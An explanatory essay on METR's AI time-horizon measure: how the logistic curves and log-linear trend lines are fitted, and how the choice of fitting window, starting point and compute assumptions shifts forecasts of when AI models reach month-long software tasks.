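# Choosing and weighting fitting windows when extrapolating AI time horizons

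## Time horizons and the straight line fitted to them

A time horizon expresses an AI model's ability as an amount of human working time. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled professional an hour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. In that paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) applied it to models released since 2019 and found that time horizons had grown roughly exponentially, from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3.

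Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which makes it easy to extend. Forecasters extend the line fitted to AI time horizons to estimate when AI models will complete software projects that take a person a month. The date they get depends heavily on which models they include in the fit.

### How METR gets one number per model

METR measures time horizons on software tasks of very different lengths. The shortest, which METR wrote itself and calls software atomic actions (SWAA), take a person between one and 30 seconds. In one, the model has to pick the shell script out of four files. Most of the rest come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation, and a 56-minute task is to write a Python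 script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples. RE-Bench adds a handful of machine learning research problems, which METR counts as eight hours each. The 2025 paper used 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR replaced that suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, and kept the method (METR, 2026).

To find out how long each task takes a person, METR pays professionals in the relevant field to do the tasks under the same conditions as the AI models, with bonuses for speed. These professionals have about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For tasks without a successful timed attempt (21 in the original suite), researchers estimated the length.

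These people know their trade but not the particular codebase. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from one of METR's own repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. So, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the hour in a one-hour time horizon is an hour of work by a new hire or freelancer, not by somebody who already knows the project.

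Each AI model attempts each task several times, about eight in the 2025 paper. It works inside a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands, see the results and try again. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at roughly human performance.

A model's success rate falls from near 100% on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest. METR fits an S-shaped curve, the logistic, to that fall:

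p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h, the time horizon, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For each model, METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It weights each task from a family of n similar tasks by 1/√n, so that twenty variations on one puzzle do not dominate the fit.

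Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2024, at 39 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope across models of 0.6 per doubling of task length. With that slope, each doubling divides the odds of success by 1.8, so the curve gives o1 a 50% chance on a 39-minute task, 35% on a 78-minute task and 65% on one of about 20 minutes. At eight hours the curve gives 10%, and o1's success rate on the eight-hour RE-Bench problems was 7%. At ten seconds it gives 99%, and o1 scored 100% on SWAA. For this model, at least, the curve fits fairly well at both ends.

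The same curve also gives horizons at other success rates. With these numbers, it crosses 80% at about 8 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues report a similar ratio for models in general.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours; AI models usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate describes such tasks as a group, and the rate on individual tasks varies widely. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

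The logistic fit uses human time as a proxy for how hard a task is for an AI model, and its assumption that the proxy works the same way at every task length seems to be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve, and found that difficulty for AI is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If so, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of ten. Frontier models crossed that flat range between early 2023 and the end of 2024, so some of the growth in horizons in those years may have required little gain in ability.

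### Five models from the January 2026 table

The values below come from Time Horizon 1.1. They show how much measured time horizons have changed and how uncertain METR's estimates for individual models are.

| Model | Developer | Released | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | OpenAI | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 60 min | 32–106 min |
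| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 320 min | 170–729 min |

METR gets the intervals from a bootstrap. It randomly draws task families from its suite, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. It repeats this many times to see how much h varies.

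All five values predate a correction in March 2026 that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which METR (2026) explained that month in a post on its modelling assumptions. Frontier models' horizons have also grown. In the same post, METR gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR published further results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's updated chart uses much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

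### The line through the points

The second stage uses only each model's time horizon and its release date, meaning the day the developer first announced it publicly. METR fits the line only to frontier models, which it defines as those with a higher horizon than every earlier model. Of the 14 models that METR remeasured for Time Horizon 1.1, 11 qualified. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so a line that reaches back to 2019 still uses their values from the old suite.

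"Every earlier model" includes only models that METR measured, and METR skips some releases. The rule also introduces a small bias, because it keeps models that score high by luck and drops those that score low by luck.

Write y for the base-2 logarithm of a model's time horizon and d for its release date, counted in days from any fixed starting day. The log-linear fit is the line

y = a + b·d

that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible (ordinary least squares). Its slope is

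b = Σ(d − d̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(d − d̄)²

where the bars mark averages over the models in the fit. With base-2 logarithms, an increase of 1 in y is one doubling of the time horizon. So b is the number of doublings per day, and 1/b is the doubling time in days. (With natural logarithms the doubling time would be 0.693/b.) To find when the line reaches a threshold H, set y equal to log₂ H and solve for the date:

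crossing date = (log₂ H − a)/b

The slope formula counts each model once, but a model's influence on the slope grows with its distance from the average release date. GPT-2, released in 2019, is years away from the cluster of models released in 2024 and 2025, so that single point strongly affects how steep the line is.

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of time horizons assumes that the horizons grow exponentially. Kwa and colleagues chose this because linear growth and a hyperbola both fitted their data poorly, while the exponential explained at least 96% of the variance in the logarithms. They also thought that, with only 12 frontier models, a curve with more parameters would be more likely to overfit than to predict well. However, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the Time Horizon 1.1 data, found that four different curves fit about equally well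 but disagree strongly about the future.

### Why one month?

A forecaster also needs to choose a target horizon. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of human work, which they count as 167 working hours, for two reasons. The first comes from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had proposed classifying AI systems by the length of task on which they beat most human experts. Ngo argued that a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would necessarily exceed human performance at writing large applications, founding startups and making new scientific discoveries. The second is that a new employee takes about a month to settle in and become worth their salary, so a model with a one-month horizon might be able to learn the context of a workplace as a person does.

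Neither reason shows that a one-month time horizon would have those effects. Ngo had in mind a general system, but METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say only that they cannot rule out that such a model, even at 50% reliability, would transform society or be capable of catastrophic harm. The threshold is also well outside the data, since no task in Time Horizon 1.1 is longer than 30 hours. Extrapolating to one month therefore assumes that the trend will hold both in the future and for tasks longer than any in the suite.

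One month is 10,020 minutes, whose base-2 logarithm is 13.3. If we count days from the release of o1 and assume that the line passes through o1's 39 minutes on day zero, then a is the base-2 logarithm of 39, or 5.3. The gap is 8 doublings. At 218 days per doubling, a figure that Kwa and colleagues use for illustration, the line reaches the one-month threshold after about 1,745 days, or 4.8 years, in September 2029.

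If o1's true horizon were half the measured value, the line would need one more doubling and the date would be 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later. A proportional error in the doubling time multiplies the entire wait, while the same proportional error in the measured horizon adds a fixed delay.

This is why METR's researchers care more about the slope than about any single model's horizon. Thomas Kwa, the 2025 paper's first author, wrote in a later note for METR that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He cared most about the long-run doubling time and the date at which the trend reaches one month. Much of the error in individual horizons is common to all models. An unusually hard batch of tasks, for example, lowers every model's measured horizon, which moves the fitted line down without changing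 its slope.

That helps only after a forecaster has decided which models to include in the fit. The fitting window is the range of release dates included, and it changes the slope by more than a factor of two. With Time Horizon 1.1, METR got a doubling time of 196 days from models released since 2019 and 89 days from those released since 2024. It used the same formula and largely the same measurements for both. Which models should a forecaster include, and what should they do if they can't tell?

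## How the fitting window changes the forecast date

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the post that introduced the new task suite, lists doubling times for three fitting windows on both the new and old suites. The ranges in brackets are 95% bootstrap intervals.

| Models released | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Doubling time, original suite |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196.5 days | 195.8 days (162–223) |
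| since 2023 | 130.8 days (107–161) | 165.3 days (129–211) |
| since 2024 | 88.6 days | 108.9 days |

METR gave no interval for the since-2024 fit on either suite, although that fit has the fewest models of the three. The 196.5-day figure has no interval either.

Changing the task suite did not change the trend fitted to the longest window, which covers the whole record, but it made the trends fitted to the other two windows faster. On the new tasks, the measured horizons of the two 2023 GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. In a window that starts in 2023, the GPT-4 versions are the earliest points, so lowering them and raising the newest models makes the fitted line steeper. In the longest window, the earliest points are GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose values did not change, so the early end of the line stays in place.

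METR's table has no row for 2025 alone. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives doubling times of three months for 2025 and four months for 2024–2025. These are close to METR's figures for models since 2024 (2.9 months) and since 2023 (4.3 months), so the post probably labels each window a year too late. The four frontier models of 2025 in METR's January table are Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A least-squares line through them gives a doubling time of 120 days, which is longer than METR's since-2024 figure. This estimate is nearly worthless because, with only four points, its ordinary 95% regression interval runs from 66 days to almost two years.

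Other published figures show the same contrast between long and short windows. For the whole record, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days (166–240) in 2025. METR's January table gives 196 days, and a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, using fits from METR's results file with models up to April 2026, gives 188. For models released in 2024 alone, Kwa and colleagues report a doubling time of 143 days with all three task sets, and about three months in an exploratory analysis without the shortest tasks. The estimate for a two-year window also changed between drafts. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the 2023–2025 growth rate within 11% of the 2019–2025 rate, and the current version puts it about 20% faster.

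### From a doubling time to a date

The simplest forecast starts from the latest model and counts doublings. Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025 with a measured time horizon of 320 minutes. The one-month threshold is 10,020 minutes, or 31.3 times as long, and

log₂ 31.3 = 4.97 doublings.

Multiplying by each doubling time gives the wait.

| Fitting window | Doubling time | Wait | Crossing date |
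|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196.5 days | 976 days | late July 2028 |
| since 2023 | 130.8 days | 650 days | early September 2027 |
| since 2024 | 88.6 days | 440 days | early February 2027 |

The first and last dates are 536 days apart, or nearly 18 months. All three forecasts use the same starting model, threshold and straight-line assumption.

The doubling times from the whole-record fit and the since-2024 fit differ by 108 days, so the forecast dates move 108 days further apart with each doubling needed to reach the threshold. They are ten months apart for a 40-hour week of human work, which is 2.9 doublings from Opus 4.5, and two and a half years apart for a 2,000-hour working year. The choice of window therefore matters little for forecasts about next year's models, but it does matter for forecasts about month-long projects.

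The starting value matters too, but less. METR's interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. If the true value were 729, the date forecast from the whole record would come about eight months earlier, and if it were 170, six months later. With the 88.6-day doubling time, the date would come three and a half months earlier or just under three months later.

Starting from a newer model also changes the dates. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, which leaves only 3.8 doublings. Starting there makes the whole-record date five months earlier, in February 2028, and the since-2024 date one month earlier, in January 2027. The whole-record date moves more because Opus 4.6's time horizon was much longer than that fit's 196-day doubling time would have predicted.

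That 12-hour figure is uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the publicly available tasks, mostly because the model had done so well on the public RE-Bench problems. The drop is three quarters of a doubling, or five months of progress at the whole-record rate and two months at the since-2024 rate.

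METR warns that Time Horizon 1.1 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so no one could confirm any of these crossings with the current tasks.

### Starting from the line instead

A forecaster can also read the date off the fitted line, ignoring the latest model's position relative to it. This makes a big difference to the date for the whole-record fit, because the latest models lie well above the line.

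METR's original suite has horizons for nearly every frontier model, so it is convenient for showing how the fitting window changes the forecast date. *AI Doubling Rate*, an interactive page built on METR's data, lists the release dates and horizons of the earliest of these models. The table below comes from refitting the trend to 16 of the 17 frontier models on that suite, excluding OpenAI's o1-preview. Opus 4.5's horizon here is 289 minutes instead of 320.

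| Models released | Models in fit | Doubling time | Line on 24 Nov 2025 | Crossing date from Opus 4.5 | Crossing date from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 16 | 196 days | 153 min | August 2028 | February 2029 |
| since 2023 | 13 | 166 days | 190 min | March 2028 | July 2028 |
| since 2024 | 11 | 131 days | 236 min | September 2027 | November 2027 |
| in 2025 | 7 | 147 days | 221 min | December 2027 | February 2028 |

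When Opus 4.5 was released, the trend line fitted to the whole record gave a horizon about half as long as the model's measured one. Starting the extrapolation from that line instead of the measured horizon therefore adds almost one doubling and makes the forecast date six months later. A line fitted only to recent models passes closer to the newest one, so starting from it adds only one or two months. Using the whole record and starting from the line both make the date later, and together they give a forecast of 2029, compared with 2027 for a forecast that uses recent models and starts from the best of them.

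The better starting point depends on why the latest model is above the trend line. If Opus 4.5 scored high by chance, or because METR's tasks happened to suit it, the next models should fall back towards the line, and the line is the better starting point. If it scored high because growth has sped up, the line's level and slope are both out of date. Starting from the latest model but using the slope of the whole record is then a compromise, because it includes the recent gains but assumes that growth returns to the old rate.

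The refit reproduces METR's original-suite doubling times for the first two windows to within about a day. For models since 2024, it gives a doubling time of 131 days, while METR reports 109. METR must have used a different selection of models or a different end date, but doesn't say which in its post. Over five doublings, the 22-day difference adds up to nearly four months, so the fastest of METR's three figures warrants the most caution.

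### How noise in the slope becomes error in the date

The forecast wait is proportional to the doubling time, which is 1/b, where b is the slope estimated by the fit. Underestimating the slope therefore causes a larger error in the wait than overestimating it by the same amount. A fitted slope 20% below the true one makes the wait 25% too long, while a slope 20% above makes it only 17% too short.

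How noisy is the slope? Suppose that measured horizons scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of σ doublings, independently for each model. The standard error of the slope is then

SE(b) = σ / √Σ(d − d̄)²

The sum under the root is the denominator of the slope formula. It grows with the number of models, but much faster with their distance from the average date. The square root is about 2,820 days for the 16 models in the refit, 1,030 for those since 2023, 615 for those since 2024 and 249 for those from 2025. If the scatter is equal, the slope from 2025 alone is therefore 11 times as noisy as the slope from the whole record, even though almost half of the models are from 2025.

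GPT-2 contributes 42% of the whole-record sum. Removing it lowers the doubling time from 196 days to 183. Its age makes the slope precise, provided progress since 2019 has followed a single line.

The uncertainty of the crossing date follows from this. If ȳ is the average log horizon of the n models in the fit, the crossing date d* for a threshold H is

d* = d̄ + (log₂ H − ȳ)/b

and for small errors its variance is approximately

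Var(d*) ≈ (σ²/b²) · [1/n + (d* − d̄)² / Σ(d − d̄)²]

The factor σ/b is the scatter expressed in days. With half a doubling of scatter and a doubling time of 196 days, it is 98 days. In the brackets, 1/n reflects uncertainty about the height of the line, and adding models of any age reduces it. The other term reflects uncertainty about the slope and grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data to the crossing, relative to the spread of the data.

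That second term is larger for short windows. The whole-record line crosses the one-month threshold about 1,820 days after its average release date, which is less than the 2,820-day spread. The 2025 line crosses 930 days after its average release date, but its spread is only 249 days. If σ is half a doubling in every window (the actual scatter runs from about 0.3 for 2025 to 0.6 for the whole record), the standard error of the crossing date is 68 days for the whole record, 107 days since 2023, 104 days since 2024 and 276 days for 2025 alone. The since-2024 fit has about the same standard error as the since-2023 fit, despite its smaller spread, because its line is steeper and the same vertical error shifts the date by fewer days.

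These standard errors are too small to use without adjustment. The formula assumes that errors are independent between models, but the models are tested on the same METR tasks, and successive models from one developer share training methods. It also assumes that the trend within the window is a straight line.

### Bias against variance

A short window gives a noisier slope, so a forecaster would only choose one to avoid a bias. If growth sped up partway through the record, the whole-record slope is a blend of the old rate and the new one, and extra old models make it more precise without making it right. Statisticians combine the two kinds of error in the mean squared error:

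mean squared error = bias² + variance

The standard errors above determine how biased the whole-record date must be before a shorter window gives a more accurate forecast. If the shorter fit has no bias, the threshold is √(107² − 68²), or about 83 days, for the since-2023 fit and about 267 days for the 2025 fit. A modest change in the trend is therefore enough to justify dropping the models from before 2023, but dropping everything before 2025 requires a large one.

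In the refit, the lines fitted to data since 2019 and since 2023 cross the threshold seven and a half months apart, well over the 83-day break-even. This gap is not a direct measure of the bias, because it also includes the noise of both fits, and because the rate that matters is the one from now until the crossing, which may match neither window. The two estimates show how much the choice of window changes the forecast date, but making that choice requires a view of what drove progress in each period, which the next two sections discuss.

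### METR's sensitivity analysis of 2025

Kwa and colleagues tested how much their own one-month date depended on noise and on choices of method. For each source of uncertainty they perturbed the data 10,000 times, refitted the trend and recorded the crossing date. They considered the following:

- which tasks are in the suite (resampling tasks)
- luck in individual attempts (resampling runs)
- which models are in the fit (resampling models)
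- how to weight similar tasks and how strongly to regularise the logistic curves (ten combinations of settings)
- noise in the human times (multiplying each task's length by a random factor, drawn to match the spread of real human times)

The central date was mid-2029, and the 80% interval was about two years wide. Kwa and colleagues say the interval was narrow because their analysis put little probability on growth much slower than one doubling every eight months.

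The paper is inconsistent about where the interval ends. Its introduction puts the one-month threshold between mid-2028 and mid-2031, but its closing summary gives an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The second interval fits a two-year width and a centre in mid-2029, so "mid-2031" is probably left over from another draft.

Kwa and colleagues also extrapolated from the models of 2024 and 2025 alone, which moved the median forecast to 2027 or even late 2026. The shift was about 2.5 years, according to METR's blog post announcing the results, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. That is more than the full width of the 80% interval. The researchers had little confidence in the shorter trend because it was based on only seven frontier models.

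The shift was larger than the 18 months between the January 2026 dates for two reasons. First, OpenAI's o3, the best model in the paper, had a horizon of 110 minutes, so 6.5 doublings remained instead of five. Second, o3 was above the trend line fitted to the whole record, so counting from o3 at 207 days per doubling gives December 2028, about half a year earlier than the paper's central date.

The forecast was not very sensitive to errors in the measured horizons. METR points out that if all its measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the arrival date would change by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months per doubling. An error of that size would therefore have changed the forecast date less than picking the wrong fitting window.

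METR's researchers knew that the interval was too narrow. In the caption to the analysis, they say that it leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the results carry over to real work, which make up most of their uncertainty. In the blog post, they warn of "substantial model error", give the choice between the two windows as their example, and say they are fairly confident only that the rate is between one and four doublings a year. At those rates, the 4.97 doublings left after Opus 4.5 would be complete between February 2027 and November 2030. That range is nearly twice as wide as the paper's interval and comes much closer to covering the difference between the two windows' forecasts.

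### Why a bootstrap cannot settle the window

METR's bootstrap resamples the tasks and attempts and refits the line, but it keeps the researcher's chosen window fixed in every draw. The resulting interval therefore describes the uncertainty in the slope, assuming that the window and a single straight line are both right for the forecast.

If the doubling time dropped from 200 days to 100 at the start of 2024, a fit to the whole record would give a value somewhere in between. If METR then had a million tasks and perfect timings, the bootstrap interval would shrink to almost nothing around that value. Better measurement would narrow the forecast's range without correcting its error about the current rate.

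Resampling the models, as Kwa and colleagues also did, gets a little closer. Some draws leave out GPT-2 and others include several copies of o3, so the slope varies more. But the draws still come from the whole record, with an old model as likely to appear as a new one, so they show only how the forecast changes when the list of models changes by chance. A forecaster who thinks that models from before 2024 came out of a different process wants to know how the forecast changes when all of those models are excluded, and a random draw will almost never exclude them all.

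In the January 2026 figures for Time Horizon 1.1, METR's 95% interval for the since-2023 doubling time is 107 to 161 days. Starting from Opus 4.5, those doubling times give crossing dates from May 2027 to early February 2028. The since-2024 date of February 2027 and the whole-record date of July 2028 both fall outside that range. Someone who saw only the since-2023 interval would think both dates very unlikely, although METR published all three doubling times in the same table.

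To account for the choice of window, a forecaster has to refit the line with different windows and decide how much to trust each one, for example by weighting them. More resampling cannot determine those weights.

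## The case for fitting the whole record since 2019

METR's researchers first fitted only recent models, then lengthened the window because they did not trust the result. In Daniel Filan's interview *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a co-author of the 2025 paper, recalls that his colleague Ben West drew the first graph in December 2024 using only that year's models and got a doubling time of four months. Kwa and colleagues describe similar exploratory work, on tasks that nearly all took people at least a minute. Models from 2023 onwards gave a doubling time of about six months, which fell to about three when the two 2023 models were left out. Such sensitivity to two models makes the trend a poor basis for a forecast, and Kwa and colleagues judged that no extrapolation from it would be robust.

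METR needed to include older models, but GPT-3 solved none of the HCAST tasks and GPT-3.5 only about 1%. So METR wrote the one-step SWAA tasks, some of which take a person under two seconds. It wrote them before running any model on them, so nobody could pick tasks to produce a neat trend. GPT-2 got 40% of them right, GPT-3 65% and GPT-3.5 95%, which was enough to estimate a time horizon for each.

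### Checking the trend against older models

Once METR had measured the older models, it could test whether the newer trend also described them. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to models from 2023 to 2025, excluding the SWAA tasks, and extended it backwards. This line had a doubling time of 172 days, compared with 207 days for the whole-record fit, and they considered the difference within the margin of error.

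GPT-2 came out about 1,490 days before GPT-4, which had a horizon of 5.4 minutes on the original suite. Extrapolating back from GPT-4 with a doubling time of 172 days, or about six months, gives GPT-2 a horizon of 0.8 seconds. METR measured 2 seconds. A three-month doubling time would give about 0.004 seconds, so that trend cannot have held since 2019. The six-month trend came fairly close to the measured value, even though neither GPT-2 nor the tasks it was measured on had been used to fit the trend.

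The same check gives a worse result with the January 2026 figures. The since-2023 fit now has a doubling time of 131 days, and GPT-4's horizon is 3.5 minutes. Extrapolating back from GPT-4 at that rate gives GPT-2 a horizon of 0.08 seconds, which is about 25 times too short. In 2025, the retrodiction was a good reason to treat the whole record as a single trend, but it is now closer to a reason against doing so.

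Thomas Kwa still stands by the long trend. In his later note for METR, he says the two most important numbers to estimate are the long-run slope, which he puts at one doubling every six to seven months, and the date when that trend reaches one month of work, which he puts at 2030. (The paper's central estimate was mid-2029.) He also says that METR did the least work that would establish a robust result, because tasks and human timings are expensive, and that there is too little data for some analyses of subsets. That limit arguably applies to a fit that uses only two years of models.

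His note also shows how a short window can mislead. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the long tasks have no human timings, so METR may be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Suppose the estimates are too long and make the newest model's horizon one doubling too high. The horizon doubled about 13 times between GPT-2 (two seconds) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes), so the error is 8% of the measured doublings. If the window starts with GPT-4o (five minutes) in May 2024, there are only six doublings, and the same error is 17%.

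In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. The correction slows the fitted trends a little, and it probably slows fits to recent data more than the fit to the whole record.

### Averaging over several waves of progress

The whole record covers several ways of improving AI models. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI mainly trained a larger model on more text. Later, developers also trained models to follow instructions, and since 2024 they have made heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeds. If each method brings quick gains while it is new and smaller ones later, a short window may cover only the quick gains from one method, while a two- or three-year forecast also has to account for what follows.

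If horizons double every 100 days in fast periods and every 300 days in slow ones, and the periods are equally long, the average rate is one doubling every 150 days. Someone who fits only a fast period expects five doublings to take 500 days, but at the average rate they take 750.

Rein suggests why the average might be steadier than its parts. He had been very sceptical of plotting horizons against time, because he expected progress to depend on arbitrary decisions by individual companies. He now thinks the trend is closer to an economic model, in which competing firms keep putting resources into better AI systems under various constraints. His colleague Megan Kinniment told IEEE Spectrum that she had not expected such a clear exponential either.

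METR's data show at least one slow period. On the new suite, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about five minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, half a doubling in 14 months. Over the next 18 months, up to Opus 4.5, it doubled six times, or once every 93 days. Measured from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 151 days. A window that starts in 2024 leaves out most of the slow period but includes all of the fast one.

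That makes the start date easy to cherry-pick. A forecaster who has already seen the graph can try several dates and keep the one that gives the most striking slope. Rein calls fitting piecewise lines to 10 or 15 points "pretty sketchy", though he leans towards the faster trend himself. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* shortened their timelines after seeing a draft with only the recent trend, then moved most of the way back after seeing the long-run trend.

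The charge of cherry-picking doesn't fit METR very well, though. West plotted the 2024 models before the team had a longer record to compare them with. The record starts in 2019 because GPT-2 is the oldest model METR tested.

Luck is also unlikely to explain the whole difference in slope. In the 16-model refit on the original suite, the since-2024 slope is 50% steeper than the whole-record slope. If models scatter around the trend by half a doubling, the standard error of the since-2024 slope is about 16% of the whole-record slope, so the gap is about three standard errors. Picking the steepest of half a dozen windows might add one standard error to the gap, and errors that several models share could add more.

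### Why a fast period might end

Kwa and colleagues suggest that horizons may have grown faster since 2024 because developers used reinforcement learning to train models as agents, which take many steps to finish a task. This could be a one-time boost. If developers got the easy gains first, growth will slow once those run out. But the researchers thought such training was more likely to raise growth above its 2019–2024 rate.

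The boost could also end because reinforcement learning started from a small base. If it takes up 1% of a developer's training compute, the developer can increase it fifty-fold without buying more chips, by giving it half of that compute. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total training compute. *METR Time Horizons* gives this as a reason to expect a slowdown, and estimates that the rapid scale-up can last "probably not much more than another year". The post adds that growth would also slow if the philosopher Toby Ord is right that recent gains came mainly from using more compute to run each model.

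Training compute may also grow more slowly. Kwa and colleagues noted that the training compute of leading models had increased at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and they doubted that it could grow by many more factors of ten within five years. They expected this to slow horizon growth somewhat, though better algorithms would partly compensate. They also expected growth to speed up again once horizons reach tens of hours, because AI systems would then do a substantial share of AI research. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours is already close to that range.

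### A model of slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much a slowdown in compute would delay long time horizons. They start from two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−φ) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C the compute used for training, and E the compute used for research experiments. A measures the quality of algorithms as a multiplier on training compute, so doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. In the second equation, algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments. The exponent φ determines how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as algorithms improve.

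Write g(X) for the growth rate of X, meaning the rate at which its logarithm rises. The first equation gives

g(Y) = γ · [g(C) + g(A)]

where γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more training compute. Dividing the second equation by A shows that g(A) is proportional to E^λ/A^φ. If algorithms improve too quickly for the available compute, that ratio falls and progress slows. If they improve too slowly, the ratio rises. Growth therefore settles where the ratio is constant, at g(A) = (λ/φ)·g(E).

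Whitfill and his co-authors then assume that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total research compute, R = C + E. All three quantities grow at the same rate, so

g(Y) = γ · (1 + λ/φ) · g(R)

They argue that time horizons and research compute both grew at constant rates between 2019 and 2025. If so, γ must also have been constant. As long as γ stays constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving the growth rate of compute doubles the horizon's doubling time.

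Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models have nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and a single slope for all the models and benchmarks explained 91% of the variation (95% after adjusting for how efficiently developers had used the compute). But they inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat at the top. They do not consider the result decisive.

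The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by *The Information* in September 2025. On those projections, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. The forecast therefore puts a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it puts that horizon seven years later than simple extrapolation does.

A slowdown delays distant milestones more because more of the wait falls after it begins. Suppose the growth rate halves two years from now. A milestone three years away on the current trend would have one year left at that point, which becomes two, so it arrives a year late. One six years away would have four years left, which become eight, so it arrives four years late. If γ also falls as compute grows, and the flattening may be a sign that it does, the delays get longer.

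The model assumes that horizon growth has been steady since 2019, so it cannot also be evidence for that. If horizon growth sped up in 2024 while compute growth did not, the two were not proportional. The slowdown in compute growth also matters much less to someone who expects the recent trend to continue. At the since-2024 rate, horizons reach the one-month threshold in early 2027, before compute growth slows in OpenAI's projection.

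The model also excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up research without extra compute, which the researchers call a software-only singularity. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. The forecast also relies on one company's spending plans as of September 2025, when they could still change a great deal. The researchers call the scenario primarily illustrative.

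### A return to seven-month doublings

*METR Time Horizons* projects an earlier slowdown, for a different reason. It estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling every three and a half months. Its best guess, from early 2026, is that growth will slow during 2026 as reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute, and that time horizons will be doubling every seven months again by 2027.

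On this view, the fast period leaves a lasting gain. Two years at the faster rate produce about seven doublings instead of three and a half, which makes horizons roughly ten times longer and puts them two years ahead of the old trend. The right forecast would then start from the latest model's horizon and apply the whole-record slope. Starting from Opus 4.5, this gives a crossing date in July 2028, well before Kwa's 2030.

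The same post gives a reason to doubt the compute model. The gains of 2024 and 2025 came without faster growth in compute costs, and the post concludes that progress depends less on compute than people had believed.

METR's 80% horizons are weak evidence of the slowdown, though commenters there saw signs of it because these horizons seemed to return to their earlier slope after o3. METR gets the 50% and 80% horizons from the same two-parameter curve, and Kwa warns that a model's 80% horizon can fall when it does better on very long tasks, because this flattens the curve. The 50% horizon showed no slowdown in early 2026. If it had doubled every seven months from Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 would have had a horizon of about seven hours, but METR measured about 12.

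### How much depends on the oldest models?

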